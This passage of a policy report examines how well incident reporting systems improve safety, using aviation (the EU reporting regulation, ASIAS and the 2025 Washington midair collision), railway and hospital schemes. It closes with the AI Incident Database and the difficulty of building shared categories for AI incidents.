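European operators had 3.5 accidents per million flights before the regulation and 1.3 after it, according to the European Commission. The contractor forecast that without the regulation, the rate would have stayed level after the third quarter of 2015. The Commission concluded that the regulation had probably contributed to the fall, but said it could not separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety measures.

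The timing weakens this claim, because the Commission itself says the accident rate had been falling since 2014, and the regulation applied only from 15 November 2015. If the rate was already falling, a forecast that assumes a level rate overstates the regulation's effect.

Accidents also became rarer where the regulation does not apply. IATA's worldwide accident rate fell by about 65% between 2005 and 2025, though this is not directly comparable with the European fall because the definitions and periods differ. Newer aircraft and better training were reducing accidents in many countries, and an interrupted time series for Europe alone cannot separate their effect from that of a European law.

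The Commission's other findings make a large effect unlikely. Reports prevent accidents only if somebody learns from them and changes something, and the Commission found no general improvement in analysis or follow-up. More reporting might still have made staff more alert, and some companies, such as ground handlers, had to analyse their occurrences for the first time. These changes could plausibly have prevented a few accidents, but not enough to explain a fall of more than 60%.

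Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether reporting works. European operators had none in 2023 and three in 2024. If the true average were a constant two a year, chance alone would produce a year with none about one time in seven and a year with three or more about one time in three, so neither year's count is good evidence that reporting had succeeded or failed.

Most deaths occur in non-commercial flying, which the reports probably cover least. The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights* (2026) gives Eurostat's count of 116 deaths in accidents involving EU-registered aircraft, up from 91 in 2024. Non-commercial flying, which includes private flights and training, accounted for 109 of them and commercial air transport for four. Authorities get nearly all their reports through organisations, but a private pilot usually has no employer to pass one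 on.

A better test would compare countries. If more reporting prevents accidents, accident rates should have fallen faster after 2015 in countries that started with little reporting, such as Germany, than in France, which already collected far more reports. Accidents are so rare that analysts might have to count serious incidents too. Until someone finds a difference like this, the evidence supports the claim that the regulation increased reporting, but only weakly supports the claim that it reduced accidents.

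### New software and a plan under review

The Commission hoped that new reporting software, ECCAIRS 2, would solve several of the problems it had found. It expected the software to be easier to use, to improve the quality of records, and to help authorities find out when another country had reported something that concerned them. ECCAIRS 2 replaced the old software in October 2020, and EASA took over its management from the Joint Research Centre. Authorities use it through a web browser, and it brings the national databases together in one European view, so states no longer have to maintain separate copies.

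Data4Safety, a programme of the Commission and EASA, combines occurrence reports with data from flight recorders, air traffic surveillance and weather services. In the case of the truck, the flight data would show how low the airliner was when it climbed away, so an analyst would not have to guess whether the crew had acted early or at the last moment. US airlines and the FAA began pooling similar data in 2007.

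Europe was still building this capacity in 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* has three new strategic priorities: using big data technologies in managing safety risks, simplifying the rules, and implementing a new legal framework for managing European airspace. All three concern how the system itself works rather than hazards that analysts found in the reports. This fits what the Commission found in 2021.

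When the Commission evaluated the regulation, staff at the authorities coded and checked reports mostly by hand. Software can reduce the time this takes. It helps less with the shortage of people who can work out why trucks keep entering a runway, or with an authority that never tells a captain who filed a report what it did in response.

EASA has also extended the strategic part of the Plan, originally due to run from 2023 to 2025, by a year to allow time for a full review of its approach. According to EASA's *Addendum to EPAS Vol I (2023-2025)*, a completely revised Plan should be ready towards the end of 2026 and apply from 2027.

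## 2007 to 2026: pooled airline data in the United States and the 2025 Washington collision

ASRS and the European repository both depend on reports that people write. Since 2007 the United States has also drawn sector-wide findings from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which adds data that aircraft and radar stations record automatically. The FAA funds ASIAS, and airlines volunteer much of the data.

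On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The collision was a severe test of ASIAS. Nine separate sets of records already included close encounters near the airport.

### What airlines put into the pool

Many of the written reports in ASIAS start in an airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an internal scheme for voluntary reports. If a crew descends below its assigned altitude and reports this to the airline, a committee from the airline's management, the pilots' union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. The committee accepts only timely, detailed reports of inadvertent mistakes, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington accident. It rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent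 crimes, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. Nobody may use an accepted report as the basis for disciplining the crew. Controllers have a similar programme.

Unlike NASA's system, which keeps the reporter's name from the FAA, an ASAP gives the FAA a seat on the committee that reads the reports. The advantage is that the people who read a report can act on it, for example by changing a procedure.

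Airlines also contribute recorder data that they download from ordinary flights under flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programmes. These data include alerts from the aircraft's collision avoidance system. It first issues a traffic advisory to warn the pilots that another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend.

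The FAA adds radar tracks and the reports that controllers must file. By the time of the NTSB's inquiry, ASIAS analysts could use hundreds of thousands of written reports, radar data from more than 120 million flights and recorder data from more than 32 million.

### Who holds the data and what a competitor can learn

The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, manages the airlines' data. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) listed 22 airlines that had signed agreements giving MITRE network access to their de-identified data. The programme gathers data from participants, removes whatever would identify the operator, and combines the rest, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2017). MITRE is therefore the intermediary between the airlines and the FAA, as NASA is for individual reporters.

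An airline can see its own data and combined figures for the others, but not another airline's records. Since 2010, according to ASIAS's *About* page, airlines have been able to compare themselves with an industry norm. A simplified example with three invented airlines shows how this works for, say, warnings that an aircraft is too close to the ground:

| | Flights | Warnings | Warnings per 10,000 flights |
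|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A | 50,000 | 30 | 6.0 |
| Airline B | 200,000 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Airline C | 250,000 | 90 | 3.6 |
| All three | 500,000 | 160 | 3.2 |

Airline A sees only its own rate, 6.0, and the combined rate, 3.2. Its managers can see from these that they have a problem. They could also subtract their own figures and find that B and C together had 130 warnings in 450,000 flights, but they couldn't tell which of the two had the lower rate.

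The protection disappears if C leaves. The combined rate for A and B is 2.8 per 10,000, and anyone can look up roughly how many flights an airline makes. Airline A can work out that the two had 70 warnings in total, subtract its own 30, and get B's exact figure. With the 45 airlines that took part in ASIAS by 2024, an airline that subtracted its own figures would learn very little about any other. A pool of three or four AI developers would be much closer to the two-airline case.

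The programme's analysis of ground-proximity warnings led the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to adopt three safety measures. In 2014 the team adopted its first measures based on ASIAS data alone, without an accident or incident to prompt them. These examples come from the programme itself, and it is hard to know whether the measures prevented a crash. But they show that analysts can find a hazard in pooled data and get the industry to respond. In 2008 the programme also launched a study of the risk of mid-air collisions.

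### The helicopter route and the runway

Helicopter Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac, across the river from the airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet and no lateral boundaries. Airliners landing on runway 33 descended over the same stretch of river. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path, and closer if it flew towards the middle of the river.

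The margin therefore depended on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. On the night of the accident, the helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller that he had the airliner in sight, but he was probably looking at a different aircraft. The helicopter was also above its altitude limit. Its altimeters probably read about 100 feet low because of errors that were each within tolerance, so the crew would have thought they were below the limit.

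The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place the route so close to the runway's approach path. It also cites the FAA's failure to review routes and available data or act on earlier recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots' eyesight. The NTSB listed the absence of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. The unused data were therefore one of several causes, and better analysis would have helped only if somebody had then moved the route.

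### What the records contained

After the accident, NTSB investigators searched each source for close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The searches cover different periods, and one event may appear in several rows, so the figures can't be added up.

| Record | Period | What it contained | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline staff reports (ASAP) | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 reports of close calls | The airline concerned; ASIAS |
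| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 26 reports | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 reports | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
| FAA near-collision database | Jan 1987 to Mar 2021 | 30 records, not all involving helicopters | Public until 2021 |
| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 reports | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 to Feb 2025 | None near the airport | Army |
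| Airline flight data (FOQA) | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic advisories and 78 resolution advisories caused by helicopters | The airline concerned; ASIAS |
| Resolution advisories received on the ground | Apr 2023 to Mar 2025 | 366 within 10 nautical miles, at least 56 involving helicopters | FAA; public, partly for a fee |
| Automatic risk screening of radar data (ARIA) | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 passes within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
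| Radar flight paths (PDARS) | Jan 2018 to Feb 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4 | FAA air traffic organisation |

The 15,214 passes in the table amount to about 13 a day, or 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights in the period. A nautical mile is nearly two kilometres, and in many cases the pilots may have had each other in sight, as the rules allowed, but the radar data don't show whether they did. Only 85 passes were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, though that is still about two a month.

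Some of the written reports described events very similar to the later accident. In April 2024, a pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the aircraft during an approach along the river, with no warning from the controller, and asked for better separation. Other ASRS reports described conditions that were also present in the 2025 collision: helicopters above their permitted altitude, a single controller handling both helicopters and airliners, and conflicts on the approach to runway 33.

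### How clear the signal was

The FAA had been monitoring collision risk before the accident. At the NTSB hearing, the acting deputy head of its air traffic organisation said that neither the organisation's analyses nor those of ASIAS had identified the airport as an outlier. This was true of the figures they had used, in which flights near the airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 between February 2020 and February 2025, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th out of 257.

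The written reports didn't stand out either. Airline staff filed 16,116 reports connected with the airport, and 85 of them, or about one in 190, described close calls with helicopters. Among controllers' mandatory reports, the proportion was about one in 1,900. Runway 33 took only about 7% of arrivals when aircraft were landing towards the north, so the most dangerous combination of traffic was infrequent. The airline, PSA, had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport, and neither had the pilots' and controllers' unions.

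But the advisory rate was a poor measure of this hazard. The collision avoidance system does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet, because so many would be false alarms that close to the ground. The helicopter route crossed the approach to runway 33 far below that height, so the most dangerous place on the river produced no resolution advisories. ASIAS had identified some risk farther up and down the river, near two bridges, where aircraft were high enough for the system to issue them. Traffic advisories are available at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them for FOQA. The rate also did not separate conflicts with helicopters from other conflicts.

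The FAA and the NTSB therefore disagree less than it first appears. The FAA saw no warning sign in its national averages, while the NTSB found plenty of evidence by looking at helicopters and airliners at one airport. The investigators knew where to look because the collision had already happened, whereas an analyst in 2023 would have had to choose among hundreds of airports and many types of conflict. The FAA official acknowledged that the agency had missed the risk. Hindsight only partly excuses this, because controllers at the airport had been asking about helicopters and airliners there since 2013.

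### Why nobody moved the route

In May 2013 a regional jet and a military helicopter nearly collided close to the site of the 2025 accident. Controllers at the tower, who had no authority over the helicopter routes, formed a working group that proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The group made further recommendations in later years, and its members told the NTSB that they got little explanation of why these were not adopted. When the group asked to mark danger areas, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart, the FAA refused because hotspots "are associated with ground or surface movement".

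The FAA's air traffic organisation had that authority and could access nearly every record in the table. But its staff used the radar flight paths mainly to study efficiency, and had not used them to track close encounters or helicopters above their altitude limit. Its automatic screening tool, ARIA, flagged 874 risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers largely checked whether anyone had broken a rule, which is bound to miss dangers that the rules permit, and they classified none of the events as a near collision. The FAA had introduced a deeper type of review in 2022, but withdrew it for revision after three months and still had no date for using it nationwide when the NTSB reported.

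The organisation also had to review its helicopter charts every year, an obvious opportunity to examine Route 4, but it could not produce any record of having done so.

PSA staff assigned to look for patterns checked the ASIAS dashboards every month, but new data took three to six months to appear there, and PSA could not see the radar data on close encounters. The airline required pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories. Resolution advisories are not issued below 900 feet, so pilots reported conflicts below that height only if they chose to.

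The Army had the least information. It did not take part in ASIAS or monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety, although Defense Department policy required it to. An Army official told the NTSB that the department had declined to pay for the programme. Radar data from January 2024 to January 2025 show that 49% of helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Army pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the area. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade responsible had one full-time safety manager for five battalions.

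Helicopter operators rarely learned that they had set off an alert in an airliner's cockpit. One civilian operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. Telling operators about these alerts was probably the simplest improvement available, since it required no statistical analysis.

Fear may have reduced the number of reports. A former quality specialist at the tower said that managers discouraged staff from filing reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable reporting. More reports might have changed little anyway, because the FAA was not using the ample evidence it already had.

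In 1974 the crew of Flight 514 died after a warning did not get from one airline to another. By 2025 the United States had largely solved the problem of collecting such warnings, but it had not made sure that anyone with access to the records had both the job of searching them for this type of danger and the power to close a route if they found it. The European Commission had found a similar weakness in 2021, when national authorities were gathering more reports but not analysing them any better.

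### The FAA's response and the 2026 secrecy order

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the collision. In March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, and later removed the whole route. It also used radar and alert data to look for conflicts around helicopter routes at other airports. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency to replace the separate ones in its branches.

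NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026. Several concern data:

- The FAA should define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of such encounters and their locations.
- It should tell everyone involved in a near collision or a resolution advisory while the relevant data still exist.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general should audit how air traffic facilities share safety data with outside operators.
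- The Army should start monitoring flight data from its helicopters.

The proposed definition matters because the NTSB's own figures use limits of 500 feet, 1,000 feet or one nautical mile, depending on the source, which makes it hard to compare Washington with Los Angeles or tell whether things are getting worse. But NTSB recommendations are not binding, and the FAA can decline them.

On 28 October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that protects from public disclosure the safety information that companies and other outside participants voluntarily share through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. The team grew out of the board that governed ASIAS, according to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025). *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the order covers safety reports, risk assessments,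 meeting records and information about whether companies have carried out recommended improvements. Members of the public generally cannot obtain this material under the Freedom of Information Act, and the protection can last indefinitely. It does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The FAA may still publish de-identified or combined information.

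The FAA argues, plausibly, that companies won't share sensitive information if it may become public. Warren Randolph, the NTSB's chief data officer, took a similar view in a talk a week later. He said that cooperation depends on trust, that trust depends on protecting information, and that more work was needed on protection (*NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety*, Aviation International News, 2026). He also promised to release the NTSB's own data faster so that operators could use it in their safety work.

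Before the Washington collision, however, the FAA already owned the radar data and airlines were already sharing their reports, so a lack of secrecy was not the main problem. The order may even make it harder for outsiders to notice when an industry has agreed on a safety improvement but not made it. The process that the FAA described in its 2025 proposal is a more relevant change. Participants enter a suspected hazard in a central registry, the US Aviation Safety Team checks it, and a specialist team, such as the one for helicopters, then works on a remedy. This makes a named group responsible for following up. But participation is voluntary, and so is adopting most of the remedies, so the FAA would still have to act on a hazard like Route 4.

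A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in November 2026 that safety gaps remained at the airport. Over four days that month, controllers assigned no altitudes to helicopters, according to Aviation International News' *Task Group* (2026). The committee had found the same lapse in recordings from the night of the collision and on an earlier visit to the tower. Even a thorough search of the radar data could have missed the lapse, because a radar track shows where a helicopter flew but not what the controller told its crew.

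The rules were also inconsistent. After the accident the FAA put "should" before every altitude on the helicopter chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitudes optional. The Army's 2007 agreement with the FAA still required helicopters to keep to them unless a controller authorised otherwise.

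## 2000 to 2026: what happened when hospitals and railways copied aviation

Railways and hospitals have copied aviation's reporting systems for about 25 years, and their results provide some evidence on whether the model works outside aviation. On US railways, a version that NASA now runs coincided with fewer derailments at three of four pilot sites. In US veterans' hospitals, another NASA-run version received about 125 reports a year. England's National Health Service receives more than three million reports a year, but it is unclear how much safer they have made patients.

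### Railways send the reports back to the company

In 2002 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway safety regulator, noticed that accidents caused by human error had barely declined in a decade. Its records showed what had happened but not why, and workers had good reasons not to explain. Managers relied on discipline, according to *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019). A 1908 law also tied an injured worker's compensation to the employer's share of the blame, so each side gained by accusing the other.

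The FRA's remedy was the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). Negotiating a model agreement with railways and unions took two years. The four pilot programs began between 2007 and 2011 at two freight railways (Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific) and two passenger railways (New Jersey Transit and Amtrak).

A train that runs through a wrongly set track switch may stay on the rails but damage the switch, and a later train may derail there. A driver who expects punishment may not report it. Under C3RS, the driver tells management about the switch and sends a confidential report to an outside agency, originally the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and now NASA. Analysts there interview the driver and de-identify the report, much as ASRS analysts do. If the event is on the agreed list, neither the railway nor the FRA punishes the driver.

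Unlike ASRS, C3RS also protects people from their employer. The larger difference is its review team, which has no equivalent in ASRS. The agency sends the de-identified report back to the railway, where this team of managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors looks for causes and proposes a remedy. Senior managers then decide whether to adopt it.

Ranney and colleagues studied each site for about five years, using interviews, staff surveys and the railways' own records. They compared derailment rates before and after either the start of C3RS or its first remedies. For two sites, they also had figures from places C3RS did not cover. Their published statistical tests imply a total of about 3,300 reports, over periods of three to six years.

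| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports (approximate) | 1,790 | 360 | 600 | 590 |
| Monthly reports per 100 eligible staff, early in the pilot | 1.37 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 3.10 |
| The same, later in the pilot | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Comparison with places outside C3RS | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Derailments | Those due to human error down 41% | Down 30% when staff used C3RS heavily | Down about 20% | No significant improvement |

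These are the best results from any of the copies, but the evidence has weaknesses. Another large safety programme began at Site 1 during the pilot. The evaluators chose which outcomes to test at each site partly by asking staff what might have improved, and they sometimes compared the periods before and after a date when staff said safety had got better. Both practices make it easier to mistake a chance improvement for an effect. Some of the decreases were not statistically significant.

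The most persuasive evidence comes from Site 2. In periods when workers stopped reporting damaged switches, derailments caused by such switches returned to their old rate. Injuries had fallen by 18% when staff used C3RS heavily, but they also returned to their earlier rate. A general improvement in railway safety would not explain that pattern.

Site 4 had by far the most reports per employee, but they produced no visible benefit. Some workers there treated a report as a way to escape punishment and gave little detail. Union members did not help carry out the remedies, and the railway disciplined one person over an offense connected with a C3RS report, who lost six months of work as a result.

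Both freight railways left C3RS after their pilot projects, although derailments had fallen at one of them. By 2019 C3RS had eight member railways, all of which carried passengers. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a new pilot at a railway in the largest US size class, but the evaluation was meant to help improve the pilot, not to measure accidents.

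The pilot programmes also did little to test pooling. Each railway learned mainly from its own workers' reports, and the plan was to analyse trends across companies only after enough of them had joined. The fall in derailments is therefore evidence for letting an outsider handle a company's reports, but it gives little evidence of whether companies learn from their competitors' reports.

### Veterans' hospitals: $15,000 a report

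The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, signed an agreement with NASA in May 2000 (Connell, 2002, *The NASA/VA Collaboration to Improve Patient Safety*). SpaceNews covered the national launch of the Patient Safety Reporting System (PSRS) in March 2002.

The PSRS followed the ASRS principles closely, but hospital staff could also report events in which a patient had died or been injured, while the ASRS excludes accidents. Federal law protected the reports, except those about crimes, deliberately unsafe acts or suspected abuse of patients. The PSRS apparently had no equivalent of the waiver that can spare a pilot a suspension.

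The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009) gives a total of about 750 reports from 2002 to 2007, between 84 and 196 a year. The system cost more than $11 million over those six years, or roughly $15,000 a report, compared with about $24 a report for ASRS.

The most likely reason for the low number is that VA already had an internal system, which also promised not to blame people for honest mistakes. Since 2000 it had collected 154,000 individual safety reports and more than 400,000 records of common events, such as falls, that hospitals review in bulk. A nurse willing to tell the hospital's safety manager had little reason to write to NASA as well.

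VA's patient safety director defended the PSRS as a "safety valve" for people who would not otherwise report. This argument is reasonable because one report of a hidden danger could be worth more than a thousand reports of falls. But the Inspector General pointed out that staff could already use several confidential hotlines, and suggested that VA consider closing the PSRS. The evaluation does not mention any change in patient care that resulted from a PSRS report.

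VA seems to have taken the advice. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* page now offers the service to any medical facility and does not mention VA. The Defense Health Agency's *Joint Patient Safety Reporting (JPSR)* (2025) describes a different system that VA shares with the military. Neither page gives a reason for the change, but the cost of running a system that received so few reports is probably enough to explain it.

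VA had trouble acting on the reports in its much busier internal system. Hospitals scored events by severity and probability to decide which to investigate. When inspectors visited, some hospitals corrected their scores and opened investigations that the original scores would not have triggered. VA's safety centre rated a sample of the hospitals' planned remedies from 2004 to 2008 and judged 52% weak and 23% strong. It did not make hospitals replace the inadequate ones.

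Because the reports were also de-identified, officials who asked about operations on the wrong part of the body could not easily trace the cases to particular hospitals, and some local safety managers kept a second set of records to do their jobs.

### England's three million reports a year

England's National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) dates from the early 2000s. Hospital staff recorded incidents in local software, and hospitals uploaded the records to a national database. Its replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), began taking records in July 2021, and the NHS closed the old system on 30 June 2024. The monthly counts in NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* add up to these annual totals:

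| Year | NRLS | LFPSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,333,074 | 2,865 | 2,335,939 |
| 2022 | 2,528,100 | 41,370 | 2,569,470 |
| 2023 | 2,279,657 | 508,848 | 2,788,505 |
| 2024 | 485,932 | 2,533,041 | 3,018,973 |

Some incidents from 2023 and 2024 may appear twice because many organisations used both systems during the change. The volume has since grown further. NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* gives 829,300 events for those three months, or about 3.3 million a year. At that rate, the NHS records as many events in two weeks as ASRS expects in a year.

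Reporting is still largely voluntary, although some deaths and severe injuries must be reported. Patients and the public can now record events too, but most records come from hospitals. Only 982 of England's 6,267 general practices had recorded anything in LFPSE by the end of 2024.

With the new software, half of all incidents reach the national system on the day they happen, whereas the typical delay under the NRLS was usually 18 to 32 days. But the change also disrupted the statistics. The monthly average of recorded fatal incidents rose from 558 under the NRLS to 1,273 under LFPSE. NHS England considers a real increase in harm unlikely. It suggests, among other explanations, that staff are still learning the new form and that the old upload process included a check on each case's severity.

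NHS England also gives priority to the most severe cases when it chooses records for national clinical review. Severe and fatal incidents make up about 1% of the total. Europe's ERCS can rank a harmless near miss highest, whereas NHS England initially gives low priority to a near miss that could have killed somebody. NHS England's approach is understandable with three million records to get through, but it loses much of the benefit of collecting near misses.

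### Macrae's criticism and the replies

The best-known critique of these systems is *The problem with incident reporting* (2015) by Carl Macrae, a psychologist who has studied safety in airlines and hospitals. Macrae argues that health care copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but left out most of what makes the reports useful: "we collect too much and do too little".

Early advocates of patient safety often used the example of an orange wire. If a mechanic finds the wire defective in one aircraft, the whole industry should quickly check it in every aircraft of the same type. Macrae points out that this response depends on people who investigate the fault and organise the repair, and that aviation had been investigating accidents for decades before it built large reporting systems. Hospitals set up their databases without a comparable tradition of investigation.

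Macrae thinks a report should prompt an inquiry and does not need to be complete or even accurate. If a patient gets somebody else's medicine, that alone justifies finding out why. Adding fields to the report form puts people off reporting and often produces wrong answers. Macrae also objects to treating a rise in reports as success. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents he cites from the NRLS, and a hospital that keeps reporting the same kind of fall is learning little from its reports. He recommends that an independent safety team receive the reports, because staff may hold back bad news from a manager who can discipline them.

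Much of this is convincing, but Macrae compares hospitals with aviation at its best. European aviation authorities and the FAA have also collected more reports than they analysed. Large reporting systems often neglect investigation and follow-up, and the problem is worse in hospitals than in aviation.

In *Opportunities for incident reporting* (2015), Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens replied that careful analysis can get more out of the reports than Macrae allowed. Their group had studied over 50,000 written accounts from primary care. They agreed that simply asking for more reports was not a solution. In his *Author response* (2015), Macrae accepted that such analysis could identify causes and help set priorities, but maintained that in many places it distracts people from making improvements.

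Another defence concerns rare events, which a single hospital may see only once. *Incident reporting* (2016) argues for solving such problems nationally. Others would focus on local learning, as in an article summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare*. The two positions are compatible, since a ward can learn why its patients fall without three million records but may need other hospitals' records to recognise a rare fault.

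The fullest defence of incident reporting in healthcare is *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, by Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018). Donaldson had a stake in the matter because he had chaired the group whose 2000 report urged the NHS to learn from its incidents. The paper cites an analysis of reported deaths in English hospitals, which found that about a third involved poor care of patients whose condition was getting worse. It also describes a Welsh organisation that analysed reports of errors with blood-thinning drugs and changed its practice. The organisation then had fewer delayed discharges and complications, and the project helped create demand for a change in Welsh rules.

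These examples show that reports can lead to improvements when somebody analyses them and follows through, but not that a national collection of millions of reports is worth its cost. Carson-Stevens and colleagues concede that few evaluations have found convincing reductions in harm, that nobody has ever analysed much of the data, and that health care has few reliable ways to turn what it learns into lasting change. They largely agree with Macrae about the present state of reporting, and differ mainly on whether better analysis would fix it.

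### Five conditions, three cases

| | C3RS | VA's PSRS | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Workers in eligible jobs | Hospital staff | Mostly hospital staff; anyone may |
| Who holds the data | An outside agency, now NASA | NASA | Hospitals and NHS England |
| Protection | No discipline for agreed events | Confidentiality, with exceptions | Anonymised national records, but no comparable waiver |
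| Staff for analysis | Outside analysts and a team at each railway | NASA analysts, with few reports to read | Too few for the volume |
| Power to change practice | Managers receive the team's proposals | None at NASA; VA receives de-identified information | Hospitals and NHS England have it, but follow-up is patchy |

The explanation that best fits the results is that a reporting system needs both the power to change practice and people whose job is to use it. The successful railway sites had a team that studied each report and managers who acted on its proposals. The PSRS had expert analysts but no direct way to change how hospitals worked. England's system has the authority to act but receives more reports than its staff can examine.

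Having an independent body hold the reports is evidently not enough to make a reporting system work. NASA ran the PSRS and now runs C3RS, and Site 4 failed even though an outside agency handled its reports. This is a serious concern for proposals to create an ASRS for AI. Legal protection also has a mixed record. It probably helped railway workers speak up, but at Site 4 it also attracted reports from people who mainly wanted the protection.

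Three cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially when several of the conditions vary together. Railways can also count derailments easily, while hospital patients may deteriorate with or without a mistake, so part of C3RS's apparent advantage may be that its results could be measured. The railways that joined were volunteers, and their managers and unions were probably more willing to cooperate than most. Comparing the four railway sites is more informative than comparing industries, because the sites used the same basic design, but that comparison still rests on one clear failure.

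## 2020 to 2026: AI incident databases and the lack of shared categories

The best-known public database of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database (AIID), began as a copy of an aviation one. Sean McGregor started work on it in late 2018 and opened it to the public in November 2020. By March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

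McGregor modeled the AIID on the NTSB's accident database, not on ASRS. Users can search the NTSB's database by location, weather, aircraft, operator and phase of flight, and investigators add their report when they finish a case. The AIID has similar search tools but no investigators.

### An accident database without investigators

McGregor took the idea of a permanent, searchable record from aviation, so that engineers could check it before repeating somebody else's mistake. He took the numbering from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of software flaws used in computer security, which gives each flaw a number that everyone can cite. The AIID numbers incidents in the same way, and several reports can share an incident number. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, had 18 reports by 2020.

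He let outside groups add their own taxonomies to the database as separate layers, rather than copying aviation's single taxonomy. Because people can use AI in any setting, he expected some incidents not to fit any fixed list. The reasons were also partly political, since the Partnership on AI, which hosted the project, brought together technology companies and campaigning non-profits. At first the incidents did not even have titles, because the members would have struggled to agree on the wording.

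The reports come mostly from the press. Anyone can submit a public document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists 143 reports from the Guardian, 95 from the Verge and 94 from the New York Times as of May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. Tesla was the company most often listed as using the AI system involved, with 39 incidents, which probably reflects how much journalists write about Tesla as well as how its cars behave.

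AIID reports usually come from journalists who were not there and rarely know which version of a model was running or what instructions it had, whereas ASRS reports come from people involved in the event, such as a captain who misread a chart. Richards and colleagues conclude that the AIID has fallen short of its original aim of helping developers avoid each other's technical mistakes. Its editors tried to obtain the missing details by collecting public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began have one.

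After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, Carl Macrae, the critic of hospital reporting, used published accounts of the crash to identify 24 sources of risk. He could do this because transport regulators had investigated the crash and released their findings, which almost never happens with other AI failures.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add their own incident records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he acknowledges that after eight years this has not happened in the way he wanted.

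### Why aviation's categories last

Even if developers contributed reports, somebody would have to make them comparable. Aviation uses ADREP for this, and ICAO publishes its main lists, including phases of flight, aircraft categories, types of operation, mass groups and occurrence categories. These lists work because aviation had standardised what they describe before anyone filed a report.

Every airline flight has the same phases as when ASRS opened in 1976: taxi, takeoff, climb, cruise, descent and landing. A regulator certifies each aircraft type, and the manufacturer needs approval for major design changes, so "Boeing 737-800" means nearly the same machine at every airline. Licences define the jobs, so when a report mentions a captain or an approach controller, an analyst in another country knows what that person should have been doing.

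ADREP is still not easy to use. European authorities left many of its fields empty, drones needed special rulings, and ICAO is updating the taxonomy again. But the taxonomy changes slowly enough that analysts can compare data from one decade to the next.

A general-purpose model has no equivalent of flight phases such as descent and landing, and a category that suits one of its uses may not apply to another. It is also hard to identify the exact product involved. *FLARE-AI* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude as an example. Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's software. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that they need these details to fix a fault, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

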